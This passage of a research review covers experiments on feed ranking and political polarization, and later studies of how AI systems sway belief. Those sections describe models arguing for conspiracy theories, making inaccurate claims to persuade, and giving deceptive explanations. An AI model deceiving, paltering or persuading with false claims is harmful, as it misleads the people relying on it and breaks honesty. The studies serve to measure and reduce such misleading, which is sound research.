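Random assignment makes it clear that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It is less clear that following activists changed people's opinions, since some may have followed activists because their views had already shifted. To test whether the effect persists, the researchers compared two groups who had chosen different feeds before the experiment. The most direct test would have been to turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences did not alter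 the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

The table gives some further support for a lasting effect. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along, as would be expected if the algorithm changes opinions fairly early and the change lasts.

The X results change how the Facebook and Instagram experiments should be interpreted. Guess and colleagues found that removing the ranked feed for three months did not change attitudes. If ranking has lasting effects, this finding is weak evidence about what happened when people first began to use it. However, the X results do not show that Facebook's ranking had changed anyone's opinions. Many Facebook users are mainly connected to friends and relatives, so the algorithm may have had less influence than on X over whose posts they chose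 to see.

Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who stopped using Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less politically polarized. This result fits their explanation, because leaving the platform removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. But it also removes everything else on Facebook, and any of that could have reduced polarization.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025). Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which looked for political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to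 the other party and support for undemocratic practices.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one half of the experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of randomly chosen users, and in the other half it inserted extra hostile posts. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

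The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been tailoring their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Both barely reached statistical significance, and they were about the same size even though the first treatment cut hostile posts by 91 per cent and the second raised them by 23 per cent. There is also no evidence that the effects last. Participants reported less anger and sadness while reading feeds with fewer hostile posts, and more while reading feeds with extra ones, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

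*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that immediately after reading posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking, users tended to feel better about their own political group and worse about the other group than they did after reading posts from a chronological feed.

Piccardi's experiment is evidence, at most, about how harshly people judge each other, which can affect their moral judgements of particular acts. Warmth towards opponents is not itself a moral view, since someone can like her Republican neighbours more than she did last week and still think their position on abortion is wrong.

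### Five redesigned feeds

The largest of the re-ranking experiments ran on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people installed a browser extension that either left their feeds alone or applied one of five new algorithms, three of which had won a competition among researchers. The table shows how each algorithm changed an index of affective polarization, which combined ratings of warmth with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party.

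| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarization (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion or curiosity | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties | −0.020 |
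| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a model expected both parties to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The overall reduction was statistically significant, as were the reductions for Add News and for the algorithm that also moved toxic posts down. All five estimates were reductions, which makes it less likely that the overall result was due to chance.

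It was also very small. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, and this part of the result was not statistically significant by itself. Stray and colleagues note that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. They also compare it with Piccardi's 2.1 degrees, but Piccardi measured only warmth towards the other party. The gap also shrinks when people cool towards their own party, as they seem to have done here, so the two experiments' effects probably differ by more than these numbers do. Piccardi's participants had agreed to use X every day on a computer, and all had a fair amount of politics in their feeds.

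The outcome most relevant to moral views is support for political violence. Participants rated how justified it was for their own party to use violence, and whether it was ever acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders. These are moral judgements of particular kinds of act, and the new feeds did not change them. The estimated effect was a 0.020 SD increase in support, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 0.02 SD. However, if most participants already condemned violence outright, their ratings had little room to fall.

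There was also no significant effect on empathy for the other party, well-being, knowledge of the news or beliefs about how much opponents supported violence. General trust in other people rose slightly.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar with and without the new algorithms, so the comparison is probably fair. But people willing to keep a research extension on their computer for months may respond to a feed differently from other people.

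The experiment lasted six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but people had used the new feeds for only three to four months when they answered the final survey. The main estimate also draws on a survey from the week before the election, when three of the algorithms had been running on Facebook for little more than a week. The extension worked only on computers, where participants averaged less than nine minutes a day on the three platforms combined. Most people mainly use social media on their phones, so changing someone's feed on every device might have a larger effect.

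### Towards what the feed promotes

In the X experiment, opinion moved towards the kind of content that the algorithm promoted and away from the majority view among participants. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, about 80 per cent did not consider the Trump investigations unacceptable and about two-thirds had a positive view of Zelensky. The ranked feed made both majorities smaller. Of the participants, 46 per cent were Democrats and 21 per cent were Republicans, so national opinion may have been different.

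The shift did not follow the majority of posts either. Even the ranked feed had nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, so a user who drifted towards the average political post would have moved left.

Gauthier and colleagues say that their results depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences, so another platform's algorithm, or a later version of X's, might shift opinion in a different direction. Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began, but he did not publicly endorse Trump until a year later. Gauthier and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company, so an algorithm may favour such content for reasons other than its owner's politics.

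Piccardi's experiment is better evidence that content determines the direction of the effect, because the researchers moved similar users both ways by adding or removing the same kind of post. Neither this experiment nor the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was designed to bring people's opinions on issues closer together. Stray and colleagues say they aimed to make conflict more constructive without enforcing consensus.

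### What experiments on individuals miss

All these experiments compare people whose feeds changed with people whose feeds did not, so they don't measure any influence that reaches both groups equally. Suppose that, over ten years, engagement-based ranking has led politicians and journalists to write more angrily, making everyone 10 points more hostile to the other party, and that a person's own ranked feed adds 1 point. An experiment that gives some people a chronological feed will find an effect of 1 point, because the angrier writing has affected both groups equally.

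*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the Facebook and Instagram experiments could not capture any effect of ranking on what people choose to post. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, since less polarized users would share less hostile content and popular accounts would have a reason to be more constructive. This is plausible but untested. Popular accounts might instead imitate the style the algorithm rewards while remaining as partisan as before.

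The same problem applies to time, because seven weeks is long for an experiment but short compared with the years many people have spent on a platform. Over those years, a small effect could accumulate or wear off as users get used to the feed. Newly followed accounts have a lasting influence, which is a reason to expect some accumulation, but people also unfollow accounts and lose interest in politics.

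A platform could measure more of these effects by changing the feeds of whole towns or networks of friends and leaving others unchanged. People would then be surrounded by others with the same kind of feed, so the experiment would include some of their influence on each other. Outside researchers can hardly do this with a browser extension, because it reaches only the scattered individuals who agree to install it.

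## Studies of feeds and what users think others believe

The field experiments mostly asked people for their own opinions, but a feed could also influence users indirectly, by changing what they believe other people think. Brady and others proposed that people learn a false norm from a feed in four steps: moral and emotional posts spread further than others, readers overestimate the outrage behind them, ranking makes the error worse, and users adjust their own views to the consensus they perceive. Researchers have tested all four steps, and the evidence is strong for the first and weak for the last.

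### Moral contagion

Psychologists use the term moral contagion for the tendency of posts with moral and emotional language to spread further. To measure it, they usually count the words in each post that are both moral and emotional, such as "evil" or "shame", and compare the count with how often people shared the post. In a 2025 replication and meta-analysis covering 27 studies and 4.8 million observations, each additional word of this kind went with about 12 per cent more sharing. At that rate, if a post without such words gets 100 shares, a similar post with two of them would get about 125 (100 × 1.12 × 1.12).

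This evidence is observational, since nobody assigned the words to posts at random. A post about a massacre is likely to contain the word "evil", but people might share it just as widely without it. Ranking may also explain part of the pattern, because people can share only what they see, and an engagement-based feed may have shown them more of these posts. Adding such a word to a post therefore won't necessarily increase sharing by 12 per cent.

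The theory, however, hardly depends on why these posts spread. Whether the cause is their wording, their subject or the ranking, moral and emotional posts will make up a larger share of what users see than of what people post. The meta-analysis supports this part of the theory well.

### Reading outrage into posts

In 2023, Brady and colleagues tested whether readers can tell how outraged a writer is. They asked people who had just posted about politics on Twitter how much outrage they felt. Other people then read the posts and rated the writers' outrage. On average, the readers saw more outrage than the writers reported, and the gap was larger among readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media.

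The comparison relies on writers reporting their own anger accurately. Someone who has just called a senator a traitor may understate her anger to a researcher. If writers do this, readers judged their anger more accurately than the comparison suggests.

The team then ran experiments with simulated feeds, in which some participants saw posts that readers tend to think are more outraged than they are. Compared with the other participants, they judged the whole network to be more outraged and thought its members accepted hostile language more readily, disliked the other side more and held more extreme views. This is good evidence that misreading individual posts can distort people's picture of a group. But the participants were judging a small, artificial network of strangers, and they might be harder to mislead about people they know.

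### Three feeds on Bluesky

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether ranking makes such errors worse. They used Bluesky, a platform similar to X that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They recruited 2,000 active users in the United States, all Democrats or Republicans, and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election.

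The first feed was chronological. The second, based on engagement, favoured posts that were popular on Bluesky and resembled ones the user had already engaged with. The third, called "diversified extremity", started with the same engagement predictions but reordered political posts. It moved constructive posts up, and moved down toxic posts and posts from accounts that posted more than five times in a day. The researchers defined a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make someone leave a discussion.

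According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement-based feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage than the chronological one before the election and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Outrage increased more than any other category. For intergroup, moral and emotional posts combined, an online summary of the paper gives increases of 5.1 per cent before the election and 23.1 per cent after it.

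The election may not be the only reason the two periods differ. Activity on Bluesky grew more than tenfold in the second half of 2024, partly because people were leaving X, and newcomers posted somewhat more outrage than established users (d = 0.29). But all three feeds drew on the same platform at the same time, so the comparison between them is still fair. It shows that engagement-based ranking can increase the outrage people see.

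The drop in toxic posts in the third feed shows mainly that the software worked, because the scoring formula in the paper's supplement penalises toxic posts directly. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), however, Brady says that the team limited the influence of extreme users without making any "top-down decision about content itself". The third feed also contained fewer intergroup, moral and emotional posts than the engagement-based one. In the paper's peer review file, a referee asked whether this would follow almost mechanically from reducing toxicity. The researchers replied that it need not, because a post such as an apology full of shame can be moral and emotional without being toxic.

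### What users thought others approved of

Each week, participants rated how appropriate other people on Bluesky considered it to post toxic political content, from −50 for very inappropriate to 50 for very appropriate. They also rated how appropriate they considered it themselves. The researchers added the second question after a referee objected that, without it, they could not tell whether a change in perception moved people towards the truth or away from it. They then calculated

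norm misperception = one person's estimate of others' approval − participants' average approval.

A positive number means that someone overestimates how permissive others are. The engagement-based feed lowered this number by about 5 points, both before and after the election. Brady and colleagues had predicted that the feed would raise it, because users would see more toxic posts and conclude that people approved of them. Instead, people who saw more toxic posts thought that others were less tolerant of them, and on average underestimated how permissive others were.

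The supplement's figures and Kellogg Insight both indicate that users underestimated others' tolerance of toxic posts. Northwestern University, however, quotes Brady as describing the opposite error, that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts". In Kellogg Insight, Brady says users underestimated others' tolerance because toxic posts often start fights, and users take the fights as a sign of disapproval. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

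The supplement's estimates imply that people with the chronological feed overestimated others' permissiveness by about 2 points, while people with the engagement-based feed underestimated it by 3 or 4. The 5-point shift therefore left the average estimate only a point or two further from the truth. People with the diversified feed were almost exactly right on average, but individuals could still have been far off, since an estimate 20 points too high and another 20 points too low cancel out.

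The engagement-based feed also lowered people's own approval of toxic posts. Before the election, their approval was 4.15 points lower than that of people with the chronological feed, and their estimate of others' approval was 5.19 points lower. Measured against others with the same feed, their error therefore shifted by only about 1 point. A referee had warned at the planning stage that the gap might hardly change if perceived and actual approval fell together. The published figure instead compares users' estimates with the approval of all participants, which makes sense in an experiment where most people on the platform have other feeds. If everyone on a platform had the engagement-based feed, the misperception might be much smaller than that figure.

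### How much toxicity users thought there was

Participants also estimated how much of the content on Bluesky was toxic and political. According to Kellogg Insight, about 6 per cent of posts were toxic. Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated this share by about 33 percentage points, and people with the engagement-based feed, who saw more toxic posts, overestimated it by about 29. This small difference is again the opposite of what the theory predicts, and it was no longer statistically significant after the election.

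The overestimate is much larger than any difference between the feeds, so ranking during the experiment can't explain most of it. People tend to overestimate small percentages of many things. Participants may also have misunderstood the question, because the labels at the ends of its scale referred to what "I see" instead of what people post.

Perceived hostility between the parties did change as predicted. After the election, people with the engagement-based feed rated the dislike between Democrats and Republicans higher than people with the chronological feed did. According to the online summary, the differences were about 3.5 points for their own side's dislike and 4.5 for the other side's, on 100-point scales. The researchers compared these ratings between feeds, not with partisans' actual dislike of each other, so the increase does not by itself prove that people became less accurate.

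The experiment therefore supports only part of the third step. Engagement-based ranking made politics look more hostile, but it did not make toxic posts seem more common or more acceptable. The uncertainty is probably larger than published. Of the 1,834 people who used their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study, and the researchers replaced missing weekly answers with the average for that person's feed. This makes people with the same feed look more alike than they are, and makes differences between feeds look more certain. The 5-point shift was clear enough that it would probably remain under a stricter method, but some smaller effects might not. Bluesky's users also lean left, and norms may work differently on a more evenly divided platform.

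### Whether users' own views followed

Participants also said how strongly they supported or opposed six policies, including restrictions on abortion and gun ownership. The feeds made no detectable difference to how extreme their answers were. Before the election, people with the engagement-based feed were 0.46 points more extreme on a 100-point scale than people with the chronological feed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.84 to 1.77. The result after the election was similar, so an increase of more than about 2 points is unlikely.

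An opinion can shift to the other side without becoming more or less extreme. Someone who moves from 70 to 30 on such a scale has changed sides but is as far from the middle as before. The Bluesky result is therefore compatible with the experiment on X, where switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction.

Researchers also asked whether members of the other party were immoral, evil or lacking in integrity, which is closer to a moral judgement. These questions were part of an index of hostility towards opponents. According to the online summary, changes in the index were small and not statistically significant.

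Brady and colleagues also did not find that the engagement-based feed made people more likely to like, share or write moral, emotional or toxic posts. This finding is much weaker evidence of no effect than the result on policies, because few participants engaged with such content. According to the summary, only 13.6 per cent ever engaged with a toxic post, and 5 per cent of participants accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. In the peer review file, the researchers calculate that, for most kinds of content, they can rule out decreases of more than about 50 to 70 per cent and increases of more than about 100 to 175 per cent. Engagement with moral posts, for example, could have risen by half without the experiment detecting it.

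People's own view of toxic posting was the only moral judgement that clearly changed. It became stricter, as did the norm they perceived, which the theory would predict if people adjust to what they think others approve of. But the influence may run the other way, since someone who has grown tired of insults may assume that everybody else has too. Seeing more insults could also have changed both answers directly. These explanations are hard to separate because, as a referee noted, the researchers randomly assigned feeds and not perceptions of norms. A better test would leave everyone's feed alone and tell a randomly chosen half what other users actually approve of. If their own judgements then moved towards the true average, perceived consensus would be the likely cause.

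### Agreement and accuracy

A feed could also bring users' beliefs together without first changing what they think others believe. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an online experiment in which Jason Burton and others tested several rankings. 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts that argued for positions on six topics, including religion, the regulation of social media and forecasts about society. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on the same topics, read feeds of three posts each and stated their beliefs again.

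The researchers used the first group's votes to choose the posts for the second group, and compared five methods.

| Ranking | Posts it favoured |
|---|---|
| Random | None in particular |
| Engagement-based | Posts with the most reactions of any kind |
| Personalized engagement-based | Posts that the reader's own political side approved of |
| Bridging-based | Posts that both liberals and conservatives approved of |
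| Intelligence-based | Posts likely to make the group's beliefs more accurate |

Personalized engagement-based ranking left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other method, although they rated its posts as more insightful. Bridging-based ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives, but only in some cases, and the university does not report that it also made their beliefs more accurate. Intelligence-based ranking made factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking did.

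A feed can bring two groups' guesses closer together without making them more accurate. Suppose the true answer to a question is 25 per cent, liberals guess 20 and conservatives guess 60. Their average error is 20 points. If a feed persuades both groups to say 50, they agree completely, but their average error rises to 25 points.

Participants read only three posts on a topic and answered straight afterwards, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of months of ordinary use. The university's account also gives no effect sizes. Because participants reported their own beliefs, not their estimates of other people's, the changes probably reflect the arguments they read more than any perceived consensus. Researchers can measure agreement on whether governments ought to regulate social media, but they can't check the answer against events, as they eventually can with a forecast.

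## Experiments on belief in claims that participants could not check

To learn why people accept claims they cannot check, researchers show participants claims already known to be true, false or baseless and vary the presentation. If participants believe the false or baseless claims as readily as the true ones, they are responding to how well supported a claim looks rather than how well supported it is. Participants could have looked up many of these claims given enough time, but they usually had only a few minutes and the information on the screen.

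### Flattering predictions

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 participants fake predictions about their future investing. Participants first supplied their birth details, took a short personality test and played a ten-round investment game. Each then read three predictions, attributed to astrology, personality psychology and an AI model. The researchers had prepared these texts in advance, regardless of participants' answers. A randomly chosen half read that they made rational decisions and would earn above-average returns, while the rest read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

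People rated the favourable AI prediction about 5.1 out of 7 for validity, meaning how convincing and accurate they found it. They rated the unfavourable version about 1.2 points lower, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the predictions convincing, but these figures support that only for the favourable ones. People rated predictions labelled as astrology 0.66 points lower than those labelled as AI, while the personality label made no clear difference.

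Flattery may not fully explain the gap. Someone who already thinks of herself as careful with money has a reason to find the favourable text more accurate, whether or not she enjoys reading it.

People who believed the AI prediction also tended to believe the astrological one, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a sign that trust in AI can resemble superstition. But in the examples they print, the three predictions are nearly identical after the opening lines, so anyone who thought the description fitted would have rated all three highly.

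A separate questionnaire about paranormal beliefs, such as reincarnation and unlucky black cats, gives better evidence. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid. People who viewed AI favourably or were interested in investing also tended to believe the predictions more, while older and more conscientious people tended to believe them less. Analytic thinking, self-reported gullibility and familiarity with AI were not clearly related to belief. These results are all correlations. People also answered the questionnaires after reading the predictions, which may have affected their answers. They rated the predictions only once, so the experiment does not show how long their belief lasted.

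### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello and others reported that conversations with a language model could reduce belief in conspiracy theories. It was unclear whether people had responded to the truth of the arguments or just to their detail. To find out, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue both for and against the theories (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026).

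In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

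| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | Its claims that were false when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

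Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in false theories about as much as it lowered it. The fall replicates the 2024 result, and the rise shows that detailed arguments can be as persuasive for a false theory as for the truth. In one conversation, a participant's confidence in the chemtrails theory, which holds that governments spray chemicals from aircraft, rose from 49 to 99 per cent.

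People also misjudged the source. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale) and said they had learned more from the supporting arguments. This may be partly because participants had chosen theories they found somewhat credible, so a model that supported the theory was also agreeing with the participant.

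The truth did have some advantage. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against, the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by about 24 percentage points. It rose by about 9 points after hearing the case for the theory from Claude or Grok, but the increase was not quite statistically significant for either model. People may want more certainty before they repeat a claim in public, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

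False statements do not seem to have been essential to raising belief. The share of Claude's claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief at least as much. GPT-4o's most accurate conversations arguing for a theory also raised belief. A model can mislead by choosing true facts that suggest a false conclusion and leaving out the context, which is called paltering.

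An instruction to be accurate cut GPT-4o's effect in favour of the theories by almost two-thirds but did not eliminate it, and did not clearly weaken the model's case against them. Part of the reduction came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of the standard model's. When the researchers told a newer model, GPT-5.2, to promote the theories without telling it to be accurate, it argued against them in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points.

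These results apply to people who were undecided at the start. Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims right after the experiment, as ethics required, so nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

### Conversations packed with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments on which features of a conversation persuade people. The experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. In each conversation, a model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions, which included telling stories, framing the issue in moral terms, and concentrating on facts and evidence. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible.

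The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and the instruction to use facts moved them by 10.6. Moral framing moved opinions less than the basic instruction did. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a percentage point on average.

Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This suggests that the number of claims matters, but the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more expert or organize its case better, and either could persuade people.

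The more persuasive conversations were also less accurate. When instructed to use facts, a version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78 per cent were accurate. That is nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and at that length a new claim would arrive about every 20 seconds, too fast for anyone to check.

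Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use fabricated information. But this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak.

The experiments measured agreement with political positions, not belief in the individual claims. A participant might doubt half the facts she heard and still think the argument had some merit.

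### Explanations for wrong answers

A single sentence of explanation can also make a false answer more believable. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 Americans each rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of this feedback was deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older model.

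One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, was holding an "Abort-a-Palooza". A deceptive explanation called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour to publicise a campaign. Wrong verdicts without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, so most of the effect came from the verdict alone.

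Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that lies are inherently more convincing, because ratings could not always move equally far in both directions. If someone already rates a true headline 4 on a 1-to-5 scale, an honest explanation can raise her rating by at most 1 point, but a deceptive one can lower it by up to 3.

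The quality of the reasoning mattered somewhat. For false headlines, explanations that did not logically support the verdict produced ratings 0.35 points lower than explanations that did, about as much as including an explanation had added. The difference for true headlines was not statistically significant. In the experiments on moral advice, ridiculous reasons likewise backfired, while good reasons had no detectable effect. People therefore seem to notice bad arguments more readily than wrong facts.

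People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly less likely to be misled by deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject of a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

One of the paper's own examples mislabels a correct explanation as deceptive, which shows how hard it is to recognise a false one. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and treats the explanation that black boxes are bright orange, so that searchers can find them, as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange. This was a trivia item, so the mistake does not affect the results for headlines, but it casts some doubt on how well the researchers checked their materials.

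### Citations that few people open

A citation suggests that a claim can be checked, which may reassure readers even if they never check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants received relevant citations from a web search, while others received random ones from searches on other people's questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

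People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. But they inspected the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (about 10 per cent), and inspecting meant only moving the mouse over a number to see a web address.

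The citation numbers looked the same whether the citations were relevant or random, so people could tell the difference only by inspecting them. People probably trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones because some participants inspected a random citation, saw that it was irrelevant and became more suspicious. After inspecting a random citation, people trusted the answer about as much as an answer with no citation (7.55 compared with 7.73). Any trust that random citations added therefore seems to have depended on people not inspecting them. However, people chose when to inspect citations, and they may have done so when they already had doubts.

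A much larger experiment had a similar result with bad references. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults AI-generated answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control would reduce crime. People trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them when they included reference links, and it made no difference whether the links were valid.

The invalid versions were mostly sound, however. The researchers replaced one reference in each of seven answers and left the other two answers unchanged because they already contained references that the AI had made up. The experiment is good evidence that people overlook a single bad reference, but not that they would trust an answer whose references were all bad.

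The finding that citations raise trust did not clearly replicate in the largest of these experiments. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. People who saw source icons under the answer did not trust it significantly more than people who saw the answer alone. Participants couldn't open the sources and judged only one answer each, so icons in a screenshot may have been too weak a signal.

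Real sources can help people who use them. In the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on wrong answers and more appropriately on right ones when the answers came with sources. Junk sources or broken links would presumably not help, according to the paper.

Outside the laboratory, people seem to open an AI system's sources even less often. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on browsing records that 900 American adults agreed to share. According to Pew's figures, which *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes, users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary.

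The summaries may not have caused all of this second difference. In a separate test of real search queries, Li and Aral found that Google produced AI answers for 49 per cent of questions but only 4 per cent of searches for a particular website. People looking for a website nearly always mean to click, so results pages without summaries would get more clicks anyway.

### The appeal of beliefs that evidence cannot refute

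Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015), in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, propose that people may sometimes prefer a belief because no evidence could count against it. They argue that accuracy is only one motive for holding a belief, and that an untestable element can protect a cherished religious or political view. Their proposal is about people in general, not users of AI.

In one of four experiments, religious people who faced facts that threatened their worldview gave less testable reasons for their beliefs. In another, political partisans who faced threatening facts became more inclined to treat an issue as a matter of moral opinion rather than fact.

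*Why People "Fly from Facts"* (Campbell and Friesen, 2015) gives the example of a parent who says that a study linked vaccines to autism. When told that later research found no link, the parent replies that whether to vaccinate is a personal right anyway. The reply moves from a claim researchers can test to one they cannot. This is not necessarily a mistake, since evidence about autism does not settle what parents have a right to decide. But if the parent had relied on the autism claim until then, they may be using the moral argument mainly to protect their decision.

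According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers speculate that many beliefs could gradually lose their connection to evidence in this way. The Society also reports that they think untestability may be valuable, because it makes convictions such as "genocide is wrong" secure.

Costello and colleagues found that participants believed a conspiracy theory less after a model argued against it, but these participants were unsure of the theory to begin with. Someone who cherishes a conspiracy theory might respond to the same facts by saying that the conspirators have hidden the evidence, which could limit how much an assistant can change beliefs by correcting facts.

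### What reduced misplaced acceptance

An ideal remedy would make people doubt wrong answers without making them doubt right ones. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, half of the participants saw a wrong answer, such as a starting dose of 500 mg for a blood pressure drug that patients normally start at 100 mg. Participants rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones (3.63 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale), so a remedy has much room to improve people's judgment.

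Many participants also saw a label or phrase that expressed high or low confidence in the answer. Low confidence reduced the accuracy rating by 0.15 points, about as much as the answer being wrong did. The reduction was similar for right and wrong answers, so low confidence made people more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was expected, because the researchers attached the labels regardless of whether the answer was right. If a chatbot expressed low confidence only when it was wrong, the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers would roughly double, to about 0.3 points, which is still small.

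People may misunderstand labels that show how confident a system is in its answer. In interviews with eight users, some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Li and Aral found that highlighting uncertain statements in orange made people trust an answer less. The reduction was smaller when well-supported statements were also highlighted in green. Explaining how AI search works, including its tendency to misinterpret sources, did not change trust on average. It increased trust among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because the explanation also described the system's safeguards. Warnings about biased writing assistants had also failed to stop the assistants from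 shifting people's attitudes, so general warnings seem to be a weak remedy.

Specific corrections worked much better. After the first conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told the misled participants that the model had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The chemtrails participant's confidence fell from 99 per cent to 10. The correction may not have fully undone the effect of the first conversation, because people who had heard only the case against their theory ended up 12.1 points below their starting level. However, the two conversations may also have differed in length and content, which could explain the difference.

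A second source helps people judge a claim only if what it tells them is related to whether the claim is true. Li and Aral showed some participants a randomly chosen percentage and told them it was the share of users who had found an answer helpful. Participants trusted answers with high percentages more than answers with low ones.

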